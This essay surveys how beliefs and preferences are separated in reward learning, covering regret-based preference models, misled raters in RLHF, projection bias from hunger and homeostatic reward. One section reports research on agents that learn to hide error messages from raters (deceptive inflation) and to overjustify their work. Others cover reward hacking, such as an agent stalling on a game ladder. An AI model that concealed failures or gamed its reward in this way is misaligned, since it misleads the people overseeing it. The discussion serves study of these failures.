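Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Ana puts the chance of rain at 0.5 and values staying dry in the rain at 10. Ben puts the chance at 0.25 and values staying dry at 20. The umbrella is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to Ana and 0.25 × 20 = 5 to Ben, so both carry it whenever the trouble of carrying it is less than 5. Their choices therefore don't reveal that Ana thinks rain is more likely or that Ben minds getting wet more. If the true chance is 0.25 and a learner assumes that everybody knows it, the learner correctly infers that Ben values staying dry at 20, but it infers 20 for Ana too, which is twice her actual value.

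The same trade is possible for any number of events. The expected value of an option *x* is

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x,s)$$

where *p(s)* is the probability the person gives to event *s*, and *u(x, s)* is what the option is worth to them if *s* happens. Now replace *p* with any other probabilities *q* that rule out none of these events, and multiply each *u* by *p/q*. Every product stays the same, and so does every choice. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accordingly derive a theory of choice in which the probabilities are not unique.

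Economists usually infer beliefs from choices by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Under this assumption, a farmer who will pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the harvest fails must think the chance of failure is one in two. But a dollar may be worth more to the farmer after a bad harvest, which economists call state-dependent utility. If it is worth twice as much then, a farmer who thinks the chance of failure is only one in three would also pay up to 50 cents.

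One way to separate a person's beliefs from their values is to collect a second kind of preference. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises a result by Karni and Schmeidler, assumes that a person can rank both ordinary bets and lotteries whose outcomes combine an event with a prize. For example, the farmer might rank a lottery with an even chance of a failed harvest and 1,000 dollars or a good harvest and nothing. Because the lottery states the chance of failure, the farmer's rankings reveal how much the farmer values money after each kind of harvest. An economist can then use the rankings of ordinary bets to calculate the farmer's own probabilities.

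Nobody can give the farmer a harvest with a stated chance of failing, so the economist has to ask about imaginary choices. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define preferences by observed choices alone, and it fits Hausman's objection that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. The economist Charles Manski has argued for the more direct solution of asking people what probabilities they have in mind. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* finds that choices can often identify both utilities and beliefs for people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones, and so depart from the formula above. That helps only where people depart from the formula in the way the theory describes.

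### A visit to the dentist

The standard model of how people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour adds up the rewards within each clip and leaves out whatever comes afterwards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, give an example in which this model looks wrong. In each of two clips, an agent takes two steps and receives a reward of −1 per step. One clip follows the best route, while the moves in the other reduce the total reward for the task by 4. The summed reward is −2 for both clips, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, although most people would surely choose the first.

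Knox and colleagues think people judge clips by regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest total reward that anyone could get from situation *s* onwards, and let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total from taking action *a* first and then acting as well as possible. The optimal advantage of the action is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The best action always has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the regret model described real people's comparisons better than summed reward did, and that the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour.

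If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns the advantages and treats them as rewards. Suppose a visit to the dentist has a reward of −2, for the time and discomfort, and skipping it leads to a reward of −10 later, from toothache.

| | Reward now | Reward later | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Skip | 0 | −10 | −10 | −8 |

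Suppose a rater compares two short clips, one of a person in the dentist's chair and one of a person staying at home. The summed reward within the clips is 2 higher for staying at home. But the rater chooses by regret, which favours the visit by 8, so with β = 1 the rater picks the visit 99.97 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes the rater compares summed rewards concludes that sitting in the dentist's chair is itself better than staying at home, by 8.

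This mistake does no harm as long as nothing else changes. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded with the exact advantages has the same best courses of action as one rewarded with the true rewards. No action earns more than 0, and every situation offers one that earns exactly 0, so the agent does best by always taking that action, which is the one the person would have wanted. The agent doesn't have to look ahead, because the rater has already done so. In their simulations, agents learned faster from these advantages than from the true rewards.

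Now suppose somebody invents a free pill that prevents tooth decay. Skipping the visit no longer leads to toothache, so the person would stay at home and avoid losing 2. A system with the learned reward still scores the visit 8 higher, so it keeps booking appointments and loses 2 each time for no benefit. The rater's belief that skipping a visit leads to toothache was true when the rater expressed it, but it still led to needless appointments because the learner stored it as a reward and so couldn't revise it when the facts changed.

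A further problem is that real learners only estimate the advantages. If the estimates add an extra 1 to the reward for every step, comparisons between clips of equal length won't reveal the error, but an agent could go round in circles collecting the extra 1 when it ought to finish its task. Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treats the estimates as rewards with one that takes whichever action has the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids. Knox and colleagues correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of those, based on whether the best available loop had a positive total and whether the agent should finish the task. Showing raters some clips that continue after a task has ended, with nothing more to gain, moved the estimates closer to the correct scale.

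Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring the later turns of the conversation. Knox and colleagues also use regret to explain this practice, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward but makes sense if it is an advantage. A rater who marks down a reply for leading the user towards a dead end has already taken the later turns into account. On this interpretation, the reward model's score includes the rater's forecast of how the conversation will go.

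They conclude that people's comparisons of clips are usually affected by where a clip starts, where it ends and how lucky the agent was along the way, all of which summed reward leaves out. They don't claim that everyone always judges by regret.

### Keeping expectations in a separate account

The regret model assumes that people know how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which the robot heads left. If the learning algorithm uses the real layout and assumes that the person knows it too, it can explain these choices only by inferring a large reward at the left edge.

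They propose that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward within the clip plus the person's own estimate of what the final situation is worth:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here *V* is whatever the person expects, even if they are wrong. The learner fits *r* and *V* together, and the false belief about the left edge ends up in *V*. The learner can separate *r* from *V* because rewards count at every step, while *V* counts only once, at the end. In the dentist example, the learner could show the rater two clips that both end with healthy teeth, one after a visit and one after taking the pill. The value the rater places on healthy teeth cancels out, and the clip with the visit scores 2 lower.

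Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One had correct beliefs, and the other thought the robot could pass through walls and come out on the far side. They made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from both. The learner needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the first person's expectations by up to eight made learning much slower. Using only clips that ended in the same place sped it up again.

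Whether a learner succeeds depends on how people actually judge clips. In the table, "yes" means that, with unlimited data, the learner will always arrive at a reward function that ranks courses of action as the person would.

| How the person judges clips | Learner assumes summed reward | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Yes | No | Yes |
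| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming that people judge by bootstrapped return is never worse than the alternatives here, but it doesn't help when someone judges by advantage and has false beliefs. The result in the second row also holds only while the environment stays the same, so it doesn't protect against the pill.

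The method requires that the person's goals depend on things the clips show, and that the person expect the effects of any one clip to wear off eventually. The second condition would exclude a rater who thinks a robot has just broken something irreplaceable. Marklund and Van Roy also point out that their learner sees outcomes as well as actions, so a clip can show the rater whether a goal has been met. An observer who sees only what a person does, as in IRL, has less information and may need stronger assumptions.

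### Means mistaken for ends

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An AI assistant should cook more vegetables for the first person and look for a healthier ice cream for the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to ask how serious it is for a learner to treat a means as an end. The mistake might seem mild, because the learner would at least encourage a machine to do what people do on the way to their goals.

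They show that it can be disastrous, using an agent that moves between three situations. The agent usually waits, then passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and goes back to waiting. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the goal's reward is 100. An average round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The agent could also stay on the stepping stone, earning −1 per step, the worst result possible.

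Although being on the stepping stone costs 1, it has a high value in the sense of expected future reward, because the goal comes next. Compared with waiting, being there is worth about 97. Now suppose the learned reward is a mixture of 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value:

$$\hat r = 0.95\,r + 0.05\,V^*$$

With the value of waiting set at 0, the stepping stone has a learned reward of −0.95 + 4.85 = 3.9. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 3.9 per step, while going round earns about 1.02. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone and gets the worst possible result, even though the learned reward is 95 per cent correct.

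Standard methods can produce a much larger error than this. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes they compare summed reward, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. With longer clips, it is a mixture of reward and value. In a well-known case from 2018, researchers trained an agent on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because collecting the key would have ended the level and stopped the learned reward.

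This is consistent with the proof that an agent can safely treat advantages as rewards, because value and advantage differ. The top of the ladder has a high value because it is a promising place to be, but staying there has a negative advantage because the agent could be going for the key. A rater who judges whether the agent is in a good position will therefore teach a more dangerous reward than one who judges whether it made the right move. Researchers could instruct raters to judge the move, although the dentist's pill would still be a problem.

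Marklund and colleagues expect the worst results when a goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist treating people who feel compelled to wash their hands or check their locks. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that had learned to value the one-minute successes could keep producing them indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave. The video game is better evidence that this can happen with rewards learned from people, because the therapist is hypothetical and the proof about small errors covers only the three-situation example.

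### Outcomes the rater doesn't see

Raters can also be wrong about what an AI system has already done, because they may see only a summary or a log of its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a rater forms a belief about what the system did and scores the behaviour by its expected reward under that belief. A learning algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything will then learn how good the behaviour looked to the rater, which may differ from how good it was.

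One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. The user gives 6 to a working installation, 0 to no attempt, −4 to a failure with a visible error and −5 to a failure with a hidden one, which is harder to fix. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it didn't try. An empty log therefore gets 0.1 × −5 = −0.5.

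| What the agent does with errors | True worth of a failure | Worth as rated | True average | Average as rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows them | −4 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hides them | −5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The learned reward is higher for hiding errors than for showing them, although the user would be better off seeing them. This would reverse only if the rater were more than 80 per cent sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. The rater's low suspicion may be reasonable at first, because an untrained agent has no particular tendency to hide errors, but training on the ratings then produces an agent that hides them.

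Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the agent gets higher ratings because raters overestimate it more. Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a distrustful rater assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent learns to print a long log that the user would rather not have. They call this *overjustification* and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that an agent that is optimal by such ratings but not in fact must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly optimal agent. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

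A learner that knew the rater's beliefs could correct for some of this, but not always for all of it. In the software example, the rating of an empty log reveals only an average over the two things that it might mean. Hidden failures worth −5 and inaction worth 0 give an average of −0.5, but so do hidden failures worth 4 and inaction worth −1. The second possibility would make hiding failures a good thing, and no number of ratings of empty logs would rule it out. In general, if *G* is the true total reward of each course of events, the totals that fit the ratings equally well are

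$$\tilde G = G + G' + c \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

where **B** is a table of the rater's beliefs, *c* is a constant, and *G′* is any change that averages out to nothing under those beliefs and that some reward function could produce. Sometimes the only such change is 0. The ratings then determine the totals apart from the constant, and Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

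Lang and colleagues compared the standard method with a belief-aware one in four small simulations. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while the belief-aware method found it in three of the four, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. The belief-aware method used the simulated rater's exact beliefs. To use it with real people, a developer would have to find out what those people believe, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated system. They suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features those people care about.

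### What raters think the agent can do

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* argues that raters also rely on beliefs about the agent itself. Its example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose the time saved on the short road is worth 2 points and going over the edge loses 100 points. A rater who puts the chance of going over the edge at 1 per cent will favour the cliff road by 2 − 1 = 1 point, while a rater who puts it at 5 per cent will favour the inland road by 5 − 2 = 3 points. They may disagree in this way even if they care equally about time and safety and have watched the same clips, in which nothing went wrong.

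The paper changes the regret model to allow for this. The rater compares clips by

$$P(\text{clip 1 over clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{\text{clip 1}} A^{\pi_b} - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} A^{\pi_b}\Big]\Big)$$

where π<sub>*b*</sub> is how the rater expects the agent to behave, and the advantage of each action is calculated on that expectation instead of assuming perfect behaviour. (The full version also discounts later steps.) If the rater expects perfect behaviour, the formula reduces to the regret model.

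Raters are often wrong to expect perfect behaviour from an agent. An agent with little training data or imprecise steering will drive imperfectly even after training, and ratings that assume otherwise may lead it to drive along the cliff. The paper therefore defines the ideal belief as the one whose ratings produce the best agent possible from the given set of comparisons. If a rater's estimate of an action's worth differs from the ideal by at most δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.9 and an error of 1, the loss can't exceed 10. The guarantee covers simple agents that learn exactly what error-free ratings imply.

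In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs, and the share of its moves that were random varied. When no moves were random, ratings from raters who correctly assumed this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when raters assumed half the moves were random. When half the moves were random, ratings based on the correct assumption led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 when raters assumed none were. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was when a tenth of the moves were random, where ratings from raters who wrongly assumed no randomness led to a higher return than ratings based on accurate beliefs (3.11 compared with 1.47).

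The team then tested whether real people's ratings depend on such beliefs. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair showing a faster and a more cautious version of the same journey. After removing people who failed attention checks and equalizing the group sizes, the team had 46 people in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

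People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The team describes the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

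The videos changed the ratings, but perhaps not only by changing beliefs about the car. Watching a crash can make people think more about danger, whoever is driving. After the videos, participants said what the car still needed to learn, and an automated analysis of their answers found less confidence in the car among those who had seen the crash. This makes the paper's explanation plausible but doesn't rule out a general increase in attention to danger. Showing participants a crash by a different, human-driven car would help distinguish the two explanations. The study also excluded more than two fifths of its participants, so a replication would be useful.

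If beliefs about the agent do affect ratings, a learned reward can go out of date when the agent improves, as it did when the pill appeared. A reward learned from people who expected a clumsy car would keep a skilful one on the inland road. The paper recommends showing raters representative examples of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training. It warns that developers who showed only successes would manipulate raters rather than inform them.

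### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Several methods try to recover what people believe as well as what they want. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that people act sensibly given their own beliefs about how things work. They first observe someone performing tasks whose goals are known and search for the beliefs that would make the person's actions sensible. They then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in other tasks.

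The method can learn people's beliefs mainly because their goals are known. In principle, it could infer beliefs and goals from the same actions, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made it too hard to learn the right beliefs. In their simulation, an existing method adapted to infer both at once did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They connect this difficulty to the planner–reward theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann. Even when the goal is known, too many beliefs can explain the same actions. For example, if someone trying to reach a flag believes that every action leads straight to it, any action makes sense. Reddy and colleagues rule out such explanations by using several tasks with different goals, or by assuming that people's beliefs are close to the truth.

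Twelve people then played a game where they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program converted each player's moves into ones that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, the players landed successfully much more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful. But Reddy and colleagues tested the final step, inferring unknown rewards, only on simulated people.

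Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, infer beliefs and rewards together. Their simulated animal forages at two boxes where food comes and goes. Coloured lights give an unreliable clue to whether a box contains food, and opening a box or walking to the other one takes effort. The animal is wrong about how often food appears and how reliable the lights are. From 5,000 steps of behaviour, Wu and colleagues estimated these mistaken assumptions, the animal's changing beliefs about each box, and how heavily it weighed the effort of each action. They could do so because they specified the structure of the task and assumed that the animal acted almost optimally on its beliefs, which left only a few numbers to estimate.

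Most of the estimates were close, and a second simulated animal built from them behaved much like the first. But the method made the estimated animal too optimistic about finding food, and offset this by overestimating the effort of opening a box. An animal that expects food but finds boxes hard to open will try them about as often as one that expects less food and finds them easier to open. This is a milder form of the umbrella problem. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the error, which it can do here because the assumed structure limits how far errors in the probabilities and in the effort can offset each other.

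Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to estimate hidden facts about a situation, which could include a user's goals or mood, before it can interpret people's comparisons. The beliefs in their theory are the learner's, not the rater's. They prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another part comes from the learner's inaccurate model of the hidden facts, and more comparisons don't remove it. The proof also assumes that the situation changes in a way that makes the learner's old mistakes about it fade, since otherwise they could build up from one step to the next.

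Developers who can talk to their raters have an easier option, Manski's, which is to ask them what they believe. Before asking which of two installations was better, developers could ask whether the rater thinks each one worked. Before asking which road a car should take, they could ask how often the rater thinks it would crash on each. They would have to assume that the answers are sincere, as they would with expressions of regret, but that is much safer than assuming that every rater knows what the agent did, what it will do next and what will come of it.

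## Whether hunger, craving and satiation change preferences

Raters find it harder to tell developers what they will want when they are hungry, tired or craving a cigarette than what they believe about a robot or a road, because what they say they will want depends on how they feel when asked. A reward learned from a person's answers at lunchtime can therefore differ from one learned in late afternoon, and researchers disagree over whether the person's preferences have also changed.

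### Visceral factors

*Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) is an influential account of what Loewenstein calls visceral factors, which include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and drug cravings. Each feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants particular things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

Loewenstein gives four reasons for distinguishing visceral factors from tastes. Pain makes people worse off even if they consume the same things, but whether different tastes would make them better off is an abstract philosophical question. Visceral factors change predictably with circumstances, such as the hours since the last meal, and leave no lasting change in how a person tends to behave. They also change faster than tastes. Finally, they depend on the body's chemical regulation, while tastes are information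 in memory about how desirable things are. The two still influence each other. For example, a taste for barbecued chicken can make someone hungry when they smell charcoal and grease.

His model of a person's total utility keeps the two apart:

$$U=\sum_t u\big(v_1(x_{t1},h_{t1},t),\;\dots,\;v_n(x_{tn},h_{tn},t)\big)$$

Here *x* is how much of each good the person consumes at time *t*, and *h* is the level of the visceral factor that affects that good. The first *v* might be the value of a meal, which depends on how hungry the person is. The outer function *u*, which stays the same, combines the values of meals, dancing and everything else.

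Loewenstein's main claim is that visceral factors have too much influence on people while they feel them and too little when they only expect or remember them. In a 1984 study, most expectant mothers said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, and most changed their minds once labour had begun. The original explanation was hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein objects that hyperbolic discounting should have led some women to change their minds as labour approached, and none did. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds. It is therefore more likely that the women had underestimated the pain than that they grew impatient as it came nearer.

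Delay also doesn't explain why bakeries blow the smell of cookies into shopping malls. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children who could have a small treat now or a better one later gave up sooner when either treat, even the better one, was in front of them. A photograph of the treats helped them wait. If a reward learner modelled only Alice's impatience as she walked past the doughnut shop, it would miss the effect of the smell.

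### Choosing next week's snack

Loewenstein calls people's difficulty in imagining a different visceral state an empathy gap. Read and van Leeuwen (*Predicting Hunger*, 1998) measured it by offering free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each employee chose from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar, to be delivered a week later. The researchers came either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people were hungry, and said which of these times they would come back. When they came back, they claimed not to know the earlier choices and let everyone choose again.

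Each row of the table describes 50 people. The last column is calculated from Read and van Leeuwen's figures for how many people changed their minds.

| State when choosing ahead | State at delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose one on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

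People did allow for how hungry they would be, since they chose more unhealthy snacks for a hungry afternoon than for after lunch. But their hunger at the time of choosing also mattered, by 22 percentage points for a hungry afternoon and 16 points for after lunch. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe this as a tendency to see which way one's tastes will change but underestimate how far. If *s* is the future state and *s′* the present one, a person predicts the utility of consuming *c* as

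$$\tilde u(c,s\mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s)+\alpha\,u(c,s')$$

α ranges from 0, where a person predicts their future tastes correctly, to 1, where they assume their present tastes will last. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating the choices of groups whose state stayed the same as true preferences. On the Boltzmann scale with β = 1, unhealthy snacks then have a lead of 1.27 for hungry people and −1.05 for full people. The lead was −0.32 when hungry people chose for a time when they would be full, which makes α about 0.31. For full people choosing for an afternoon when they would be hungry, α is about 0.44.

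The last column casts doubt on that suggestion. Among people who were full both times, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the appeal of anything available immediately, and compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. The study also used time of day as a proxy for hunger, so tiredness may have contributed to the afternoon choices.

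A reward function learned from these choices would differ greatly depending on when people made them. The lead of unhealthy snacks over healthy ones ranges from −1.05, when full people choose in advance, to 2.44, when hungry people choose on the day.

Projection bias also affects predictions about slower changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which people without kidney disease predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. A reward function learned from healthy people's opinions of illness could underestimate patients' quality of life in the same way.

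People don't reliably correct these mistakes in hindsight. In the *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* experiments, tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to visceral states, while rested people underestimated the influence of those states. This happened whether they were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. If a developer asks people which of their choices were due to hunger, the answers will depend partly on whether they have eaten.

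### Changing tastes or changing circumstances

On one reading of these findings, people's tastes change with their state. Someone who ranks the doughnut above the salad before lunch and below it afterwards has two rankings, and neither has to be the real one. On the other reading, tastes are stable and only circumstances change. The person always wants to eat when hungry and stop when full, and lunch only changes whether they are hungry or full. Carroll and colleagues trace the dispute to work by the economist John Harsanyi in 1953 and by Stigler and Becker in 1977. Bernheim and Rangel count a meal when hungry and the same meal when full as different options, which fits the second reading.

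Carroll and colleagues also mention Dietrich and List's 2013 distinction between fundamental and derived preferences. Wanting a doughnut only because it will stop hunger is a derived preference. That preference can disappear after lunch while the wish not to be hungry stays the same. Coming to dislike sweet food, or ceasing to care about health, would be a change in fundamental preferences.

It can be hard to tell what kind of change an experiment has found. In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2025) had 70 people fast overnight before each of two sessions and gave them a protein shake at only one. They chose between pairs of foods, each shown as a picture with a nutritional grade. When hungry, they were more likely to choose the tastier food over the healthier one, and the model that best fitted their choices gave taste more weight relative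 to health.

This apparent change in taste is consistent with people always wanting energy when they lack it, since hunger had a markedly stronger effect on choices between high-calorie and low-calorie foods. Attention may also explain part of the effect. When hungry, participants looked even more at the pictures, and relatively less at the nutritional grades, than they did when full. In March and Gluth's analysis, attention to the tastier option accounted for 0.08 of hunger's 0.27 effect on choice, or about 30 per cent, although the estimate is imprecise. To that extent, hungry people may have been overlooking information rather than caring less about health, but a reward function learned only from their choices would encode both as a liking for tasty food.

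Hunger doesn't seem to make people more impulsive in general. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) tested 70 people on three kinds of choice, both when hungry and when full. Hunger led them to choose tastier food, but it didn't make them more likely to take a smaller book voucher sooner or to keep money that could have gone to a charity. The voucher result fits Loewenstein's prediction that a hungry person would treat delayed money as usual. The charity result doesn't fit his prediction that intense visceral states make people more selfish, though missing breakfast may be too mild to test it. A learner that modeled hunger by lowering β for all of a person's choices would be wrong about most of them.

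### One rule for every level of hunger

If an economist can add a new circumstance whenever choices change, no observation could count against the claim that tastes are stable. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies how the circumstance affects reward.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, do this for bodily needs. The body keeps quantities such as glucose and temperature near a set point, the level at which it works best. Keramati and Gutkin define drive, *D*, as the distance between the body's present state *H* and the set point. The reward of an outcome that changes the state by *K* is the resulting fall in drive:

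$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

Suppose the set point for food is 10 and drive is the squared distance from it. The reward for eating one more unit is then as follows.

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same unit of food goes from very attractive to slightly unpleasant, but the rule and the set point never change. The rule could also be wrong, and an experimenter could test it. If an animal at level 4 valued the food at 11, and at level 9 valued it at 1, the rule would predict a value of 5 at level 7.

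A learner that doesn't know the level can badly misestimate rewards. Suppose an animal decides whether to eat, half the time at level 9 and half at level 10. With β = 1, it eats 73 per cent of the time at level 9 and 27 per cent at level 10, which averages 50 per cent. The learner infers that food is worth nothing to the animal, when it is worth 1 at level 9 and −1 at level 10.

Under this definition, an animal also gains nothing by creating a need in order to satisfy it. Falling from level 10 to level 4 gives a reward of −36, and eating six units to get back gives +36. If the animal discounts the future, the loss counts for more because it comes first. But a machine that learned only from meals would count the reward for eating and leave out the earlier loss, so it could gain by letting people go hungry before feeding them.

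Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point. Without discounting, the total would depend only on where the animal starts and finishes, so a path through near-starvation would earn as much reward as a direct one. They see this as a reason for animals to discount.

An animal's current internal state doesn't always explain its behaviour, because animals also prepare for needs they expect. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, just after a warning signal. Over eight days, the injections lowered their temperature less and less. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned the same response, because warming up in advance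 reduced the later deviation from its normal temperature. An observer who knew only that the animals started at a normal temperature might conclude that they liked being too warm.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate how well a food will meet their bodily needs partly from its taste, and overeat palatable food when they overestimate its benefit. Such an animal could eat too much because of this mistaken belief, even if its preferences were stable.

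### Worms and mice

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals whose needs differ or change. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. They kept worms at 20°C, either with plenty of food or with none, then put them on plates without food that were warmer at one end. The fed worms gathered near 20°C, while the starved worms moved away from it.

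Yamaguchi and colleagues tracked the worms for an hour and inferred the value of each combination of temperature and rate of temperature change. For the fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20°C. They valued warming when they were colder than that and cooling when they were warmer. The starved worms used only the temperature, not its rate of change, to escape 20°C.

Hunger may have reversed the worms' preference, but the starved worms had also spent their time at 20°C without food, so they may have learned to associate that temperature with a lack of food. Both groups could then have wanted food and differed only in where they expected to find it. The inferred functions contain only temperature, so they would represent any such expectation as a liking or dislike for 20°C. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by feeding worms at 20°C and then starving them at another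 temperature. If they still sought 20°C, the learned association would be the better explanation.

Needs can also change while an observer is watching. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten thirsty mice could drink at one end point. Ten others had not gone short of water and had nowhere to drink in the maze. The method assumes that the reward at place *s* and time *t* is

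$$r_t(s)=\sum_k w_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Each *u*<sub>*k*</sub> is a fixed map that assigns a reward to every place in the maze, and each weight *w* drifts slowly over time. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another on the way home. For the other mice, it found a map that represented exploring.

These results fit either reading. The changing weights could mean that the animals' tastes changed, or the fixed maps could represent stable tastes and the weights could measure thirst or fatigue. But Ashwood and colleagues inferred the weights from the animals' movements, not from any measurement of thirst. Larger weights also make the predicted choices less random, as a larger β would, so if all the weights fell together, a mouse might want everything less or might be choosing more carelessly. Comparing the water weight with how much each mouse had recently drunk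 would show whether the weight tracks thirst.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) assume that an animal switches between several hidden modes, such as seeking water and going home, each with its own reward function. The chance of switching depends on where the animal is. For example, a mouse near the water has probably just drunk and is likely to look for something else, while one far away has probably not drunk for some time and may be getting thirsty. Within each mode, rewards and actions can also depend on where the animal has recently been. On two animal datasets, this method outperformed versions that left out history.

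The more history a model includes, the less its reward function has to change over time. If the model had a record of everything the mouse had drunk and done, one fixed reward function might explain all its choices. Location is a crude substitute for such a record, because a mouse that has waited beside the water without drinking is still thirsty.

### Tiring of a song

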